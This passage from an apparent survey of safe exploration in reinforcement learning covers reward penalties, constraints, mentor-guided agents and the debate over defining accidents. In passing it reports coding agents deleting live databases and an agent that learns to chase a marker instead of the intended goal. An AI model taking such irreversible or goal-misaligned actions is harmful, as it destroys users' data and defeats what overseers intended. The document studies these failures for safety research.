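Requiring that the agent be able to return raises a different problem, because the requirement concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call instructions of this kind modal tasks, such as an instruction that the agent should always be able to get back to where it started, whether or not it ever does.

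A robot starts in the hall of a house with a cellar. In one version of the house the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind anyone who goes down. If the robot goes down to the cellar and waits there, it goes through the same states and actions in both versions. An ordinary reward depends only on those states and actions, so its total is the same in both, even though the robot has obeyed the instruction in the first version and broken it in the second.

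Skalse and Abate prove this in general. For any one set of dynamics, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal task does, but no single ordinary reward does so for every set of dynamics unless the task only appears to depend on the dynamics. Bowling and colleagues' account also doesn't cover the instruction, regardless of the axioms, because they define goals as preferences over histories, and here the histories are identical.

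A designer who knows the dynamics can write a reward that penalises unrecoverable states. Once somebody has noticed the lock in the second house, they can attach a penalty to its cellar. For the rover's map of Mars, a program could find every square from which the rover can get home and penalise the rest. Skalse and Abate object that this requires listing all the states that allow a return, which takes detailed knowledge of the environment. An agent exploring unfamiliar ground doesn't have that list and can complete it only by exploring, by which time it would no longer need the reward.

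A better reply is that the agent can work out the list from its current beliefs and update the penalties as it learns. This can work, and Moldovan and Abbeel's rover calculated its chance of return in roughly this way. But such a reward takes a model of the dynamics as an input, so the designer has solved the problem with what Skalse and Abate call a modal reward, rather than an ordinary one.

The result depends on a demanding standard. If a task is just one fixed policy, a reward for it always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, so the agent would have nothing left to learn.

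Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. That seems the right standard for exploration, since an exploring agent mostly follows policies that are not yet the best. They prove that, under this standard, no single reward can express an objective with a constraint, except in trivial cases such as when every policy already meets the constraint.

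### Experiments with penalties and constraints

Massiani and colleagues' theorem implies that no penalty is too large, at least when the result of each action is certain and the agent can avoid failure. But the theorem is about the best policy, which a learning agent still has to find. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration in practice.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small grid world where an agent must cross an island without entering the water. Entering the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. The agent explored at first and fell in. It then learned to rate every square as dangerous, and stepped back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. The policy was safe but useless, like standing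 still in the route example, except that here a safe path to the goal existed.

Mani and colleagues then gave a second agent each square's distance from the water. This agent learned to reach the goal under the same penalty. The first agent's trouble therefore came from the penalty combined with its inability to tell which squares were risky. Mani and colleagues also report that constraints often make agents too cautious, so their experiment isn't a reason to prefer constraints to penalties.

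*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compared the two more directly. Its agents had to collect data and finish at set locations, and the researchers trained them 30 times under each of three schemes.

| Treatment of the finishing requirement | Average steps to complete the task |
|---|---|
| Penalty adjusted during training to meet the requirement | 18.1 |
| No penalty | 27.8 |
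| Large fixed penalty for failing | 105.8 |

The large penalty was much worse than none. The failure here was an unfinished task rather than a danger, but the learning problem is similar. A likely reason, given in *CSPO* (2026), is that large penalty coefficients can make policy updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

The adjusted penalty in the first row is the usual way to solve a constrained problem. The algorithm trains the agent on reward minus λ times cost, and keeps changing λ:

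λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − β))

Here J is the current expected cost and η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. A fixed penalty is the special case where η is 0. Experiments of this kind therefore mainly compare a weight that a person chose in advance with one that an algorithm finds during training.

Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard fixed and adjusted penalties are to tune, using a classification task with no exploring agent. The classifier's average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, and none came within a percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as values of η, the adjusted penalty reached the target 15 times. The classifier was 84% accurate when the adjusted penalty reached the target, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. They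 concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

More complicated behaviour requires more weights. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that designing rewards by hand became harder as the wanted behaviour became more complex. It proposes that designers instead state how often certain events may happen.

Constraint methods can be unstable. In the route example with a 5% limit, λ would hover around 40 while the robot kept switching between A and B. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes severe swings of this kind when a neural network learns a separate λ for every state, and presents a method to damp them.

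Another approach multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows as the agent breaks a constraint. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this also shrinks any penalties in the reward. A reward of −2 becomes −0.2 when δ is 0.9, so the agent can gain by breaking the constraint. The paper therefore makes every part of the reward zero or positive.

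Some of the best evidence for penalties comes from Nangue Tasse and colleagues. Their agents can't calculate D and C, so each agent uses the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates and updates the penalty as it learns. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the attempt, this method had far fewer failures than two constrained algorithms whose limit was zero, but it also earned less reward. The constrained algorithms failed to meet their own limit, so the result is stronger evidence against those algorithms than against constraints in general. The agent also needed accidents to learn how large the penalty should be, which is acceptable only in simulation.

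Penalties can also work when exploration is the whole task. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent tries to spread its visits widely over a grid while limiting its visits to holes. When the researchers reduced the cost of visiting a hole, they needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar results, so someone still had to match the coefficient to the scale of the costs.

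Ending an attempt at the first accident also affects such comparisons. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without touching pillars. When a collision ended the attempt, an agent without an extra safety term in its reward ended up colliding on every attempt. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step inside one. They don't report what caused the repeated collisions, but the arm also received a small penalty for every step, and a collision would have ended those penalties.

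The case for penalties is therefore strongest when someone has marked the unwanted states, no risk is acceptable and the agent can practise in simulation. A fixed reward is a poor fit when people accept risk only up to a limit, or when they want an agent to remain able to return as it explores unmapped places. The experiments show that a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning, but not that every fixed penalty does. They also don't show how a designer should penalise or limit a danger that nobody has thought to mark.

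## An agent that does not know in advance what is dangerous

Penalties and constraints only work once someone has specified what is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent without this information ends up destroyed or incapacitated if it explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts well.

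### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to cope with every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This class includes worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change after a million steps. The agent never gets a restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is a discounted average of its expected future rewards.

The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

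V\* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. V^π is the value of the agent's own policy, and V\* is the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. This is a forgiving standard. An agent stuck at the bottom of a crater meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

Under the No Heaven assumption, the real environment never offers almost maximal rewards forever. The theorem then shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it.

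### Why the agent tries everything

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take any plan, such as jumping off the roof, and a situation that keeps recurring, such as standing on the roof. Suppose the agent jumps only three times, however often it is up there.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth jump, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could calculate its probabilities too, so it belongs to the class.
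3. The agent never makes the fourth jump, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.
4. In the second world, the agent is repeatedly one jump away from a value of 1, while its own value stays clearly below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep jumping.
5. If each jump has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N jumps is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, that is about 0.005% after 10,000 jumps.

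One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. "Incapacitated" is therefore an interpretation of the theorem, and how well it fits depends on the agent.

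The proof also doesn't depend on the reward for the event, so it applies to breaking an heirloom or injuring a bystander even when the agent earns a high reward for doing so.

### Does a realistic agent face the same choice?

The agent has to keep jumping because it can't rule out that the next jump leads to paradise. Anyone who knows about gravity can rule that out, but they have to learn about gravity some way other than by jumping. In a forum post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Cohen writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore for the agent.

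A reader of the post objected that people don't have to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This claim is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the proof depends on the imaginary worlds in which one more try leads to paradise.

Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why the agent shouldn't simply maximise its expected reward given its beliefs, as a Bayesian agent does. Such an agent can decide that exploring is no longer worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always earns 0.5 and another that earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never earn anything. Trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to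 about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever earn anything falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action.

Cohen replied to Wei Dai that everything depends on the agent's initial beliefs, since almost any policy is the best one for some set of beliefs. A Bayesian agent that starts out confident that jumping off a roof is harmless will jump. The Bayesian approach therefore lets an agent use knowledge about danger but doesn't provide that knowledge.

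Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that some exploration can still be safe. He tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is confident that they won't poison him. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow, though it would still need some basis for that confidence.

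### Letting a mentor explore

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version of the problem, which they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess. A mentor who knows the answer solves the problem with one demonstration.

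Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor do its exploring. It keeps a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control to the mentor. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep learning large amounts forever, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

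Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, although it handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, and they warn that it could generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on what it has learned.

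A mentor who acts can protect the agent from dangers that the mentor cannot identify. Some disastrous sequences of actions are so long and strange that no sensible person would carry them out, even though that person might not recognise the danger. A supervisor who only vetoes the agent's actions has to recognise the danger early enough to stop it. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studied human intervention in Atari games, distinguishes catastrophes that the agent can avoid at the last moment from those it can't. In Pong, for example, the agent may make the mistake that loses a point hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

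*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If its underestimates are 0.6 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right, it takes those actions with those probabilities and asks for help with probability 0.1. It asks less often as its estimates improve.

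### How often must it ask?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut and others, defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. It deals only with avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper also requires the agent to do its job well, and measures this by regret:

regret = E[mentor's total reward] − E[agent's total reward]

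The mentor and the agent start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step afterwards. The agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, since no policy can do better from Hell.

The agent needs to apply advice from one state to similar ones. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice in s. Plaut and colleagues assume that

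|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

The left side is the change in risk when the agent is in s but uses advice given in s′. The paper's example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, treating one spot as the mentor treated the other could add at most 0.01 to the risk.

At each step, the agent picks a provisional action. It then checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar state, and asks for help if not. This resembles García and Fernández's distinction between known and unknown states, except that familiarity here depends on the action as well as the state.

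Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, even when mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. Both are roughly proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask its mentor about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 534,000 if n is 10. A mentor who has to answer questions at more than half of the steps might save little work by using the agent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it can ask so many questions and partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

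Sometimes the agent has no mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut give the agent a policy that works in familiar situations and the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount of reward, and the reward can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore try slightly unfamiliar situations, where a mistake loses a limited amount of reward, and learn from them.

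Liaw and Plaut also prove that if inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret. They prove that if every input is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero, because the agent has to act to find out whether acting is profitable or disastrous. The approach also needs a harmless way of doing nothing, which a helicopter in mid-air doesn't have.

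### Labelling accidents that have not happened

An agent can also ask a person about situations it has only simulated. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST, which assumes that the person can recognise unsafe states but has limited time. The agent first learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. It uses this model to generate sequences of behaviour, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent then plans its real behaviour using a reward based on their predictions.

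ReQueST invents four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

| The agent imagines behaviour that… | What the answer helps with |
|---|---|
| the networks disagree about | Settling uncertain cases |
| the networks rate highest | Finding bad behaviour that they mistake for good |
| the networks rate lowest | Learning what unsafe states look like |
| differs most from earlier examples | Covering situations nobody has asked about |

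In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square without entering a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left, so it rarely went near the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right and had to go round the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Two other methods could query only states the agent had visited in training. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

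Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that imagination would be necessary, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other tasks. They also used a program that always gave the right label in place of a person. In a car racing game, ReQueST again did better than the other two methods, even though the car started in the same way in training and testing.

The agent still needed experience to build its model of the world. In these experiments it mostly got that experience by acting at random, which could lead it into the states that the rest of the method avoids. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing one model for many tasks, or building it from safe demonstrations and records of past failures. Even then, the agent can only imagine dangers that its model can represent, and the person has to recognise them on sight. If the person labelled a room with an odourless gas leak "neutral",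 the agent would learn that the room is fine.

### Learning from how careful people are

People also reveal what they consider dangerous through their behaviour, without being asked. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward from someone's behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A person who walks round a puddle and one who walks round a pit may take the same path. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, point out that the person avoiding the pit will also walk more carefully.

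The environment is a small grid with a cliff along one side. The player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so each extra level of care halves the chance of a slip, but it also loses the player more points.

The player's choice of c indicates how bad the fall would be. Suppose the player loses 1 point for each level of care and every slip leads over the edge. Going from level 4 to level 5 lowers the chance of falling by 1/32, and going on to level 6 lowers it by another 1/64. A player who stops at level 5 must therefore think a fall would lose them between 32 and 64 points. One who stops at level 10 must think it would lose them between 1,024 and 2,048.

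Hanslope and Aitchison first tried a standard method that ignores care. After 10,000 simulated runs, it had found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their own method captured the severity of the penalty from 100 runs by a program that played optimally. It also did so from ten runs by one of the researchers, who showed care by holding a key down for longer, although these estimates varied considerably. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of care.

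A real operator doesn't specify how careful they are being, so a robot would have to infer it, perhaps from how slowly the operator moves. It would also learn only what the operator believes is dangerous. People handle harmless spiders with great care and may walk calmly past a live cable if they don't know it is live.

### An accident from whose point of view?

All these methods depend on someone's judgement of what is dangerous. A dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, was partly about whose judgement defines safe exploration. It began when Evan Hubinger criticised the idea that safe exploration means avoiding accidental mistakes, a definition he had found in a comment by Shah. Shah explained that he was only reporting how machine learning researchers use the term.

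Hubinger considered three possible points of view and found problems with each. Applied to the rescue robot that crossed the pallet fast and landed hard, they give different answers:

| Point of view | What counts as an accident | Is the hard landing one? | Hubinger's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | Any failure people did not intend | Yes | Covers most of AI safety |
| The training reward's | Behaviour that the reward scores badly | No, since reward was distance | Covers every failure to generalise |
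| The agent's | A failure by the standard of its own goals | No, if its goal is distance | Only means the agent isn't capable enough |

Hubinger proposed a definition based on two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, meaning one training attempt, an agent explores to find out what situation it is in. Reward already encourages this if the information helps the agent score well. Across episodes, the training process has to gather varied experience, which can mean sacrificing the current attempt, for example by crashing a car to get data about crashes. He defined safe exploration as improving this second kind, mainly so that it sacrifices less reward.

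Shah agreed that the engineer's point of view makes little sense as a definition for very powerful systems, but thought it suited current ones. An engineer who wants a car to learn without any collisions knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge in training. Shah also asked for a situation that counts as safe exploration under one definition but not the other. Hubinger couldn't give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning.

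The coding agents that deleted live databases are such a case if the definition takes the engineer's point of view. Nobody was training them at the time, so they weren't exploring across training episodes. To the data's owners, the deletions were certainly accidental mistakes. Shah was willing to let "safe exploration" cover both kinds, which seems sensible, since an agent can do irreversible damage while finding out what situation it is in.

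One of the developers of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with goals to reach and hazards to avoid, expected the distinction to fade anyway. People learn continuously, without episodes, and future agents may do the same. The developer also expected a gradual scale from wanted to unwanted outcomes to replace the strict division between accidents and other outcomes. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but engineers would also like it to avoid movements that slowly wear out its joints.

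Hubinger's strongest point is that better exploration does not correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal. An agent trained in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit might learn to look for arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow is not at the exit, it may explore skilfully and reach the arrow without making any mistake by its own standard. It has no reason to check whether people wanted it to find the exit instead, so exploring better would only get it to the arrow sooner.

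### Does low regret already cover safety?

Another participant suggested that safe exploration needs no separate definition, and that a designer should instead add up regret over the whole of training. If a catastrophe would account for most of the total, any algorithm with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while it learns. This works well for traps that permanently reduce reward, such as Hell in the two-action example.

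Regret works less well for harm that is brief or reduces reward only slightly. An algorithm is considered good if its regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over a million steps, its regret could be about 1,000. If each crash loses 100 points, the algorithm could crash ten times and still be considered good.

An unwanted state with a high reward is a harder test. In the task with the box, the visible reward favours pushing it into the corner, while the hidden score favours the detour. Compared with the better of the two routes, the regret for each attempt is:

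| Route | Regret on the visible reward | Regret on the hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 0 | 8 |
| Go round and push it to the right | 2 | 0 |

An algorithm with low regret on the visible reward will learn to push the box into the corner. Low regret ensures safety only if the reward already includes everything people want, the same condition that the penalty proposal had to meet. *Trial without Error* deliberately created a similar case in Pong by defining it as a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen. That is not a bad outcome in the ordinary game, so regret based on the game's score would not count it.

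Comparing the agent with a mentor instead of the best possible policy doesn't solve this by itself. If the mentor takes the detour, an agent that pushes the box into the corner has a regret of −2 on the visible reward, so it appears to have done better than the mentor. But the agent designed by Plaut and colleagues never sees reward and learns only from the mentor's actions. Their bound therefore holds for any reward function, including the hidden score, as long as their other assumptions hold. If the mentor takes the detour, the agent must do nearly as well as the mentor on both scores, even if nobody writes the hidden one down.

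Mentee has no such protection, because it uses the mentor to learn about the world and then maximises reward. If it learns that the corner route earns more, it will take that route even though its mentor never did. Departing from the mentor's behaviour also let it earn more than its mentor on the grid with traps, where the reward did account for the danger.
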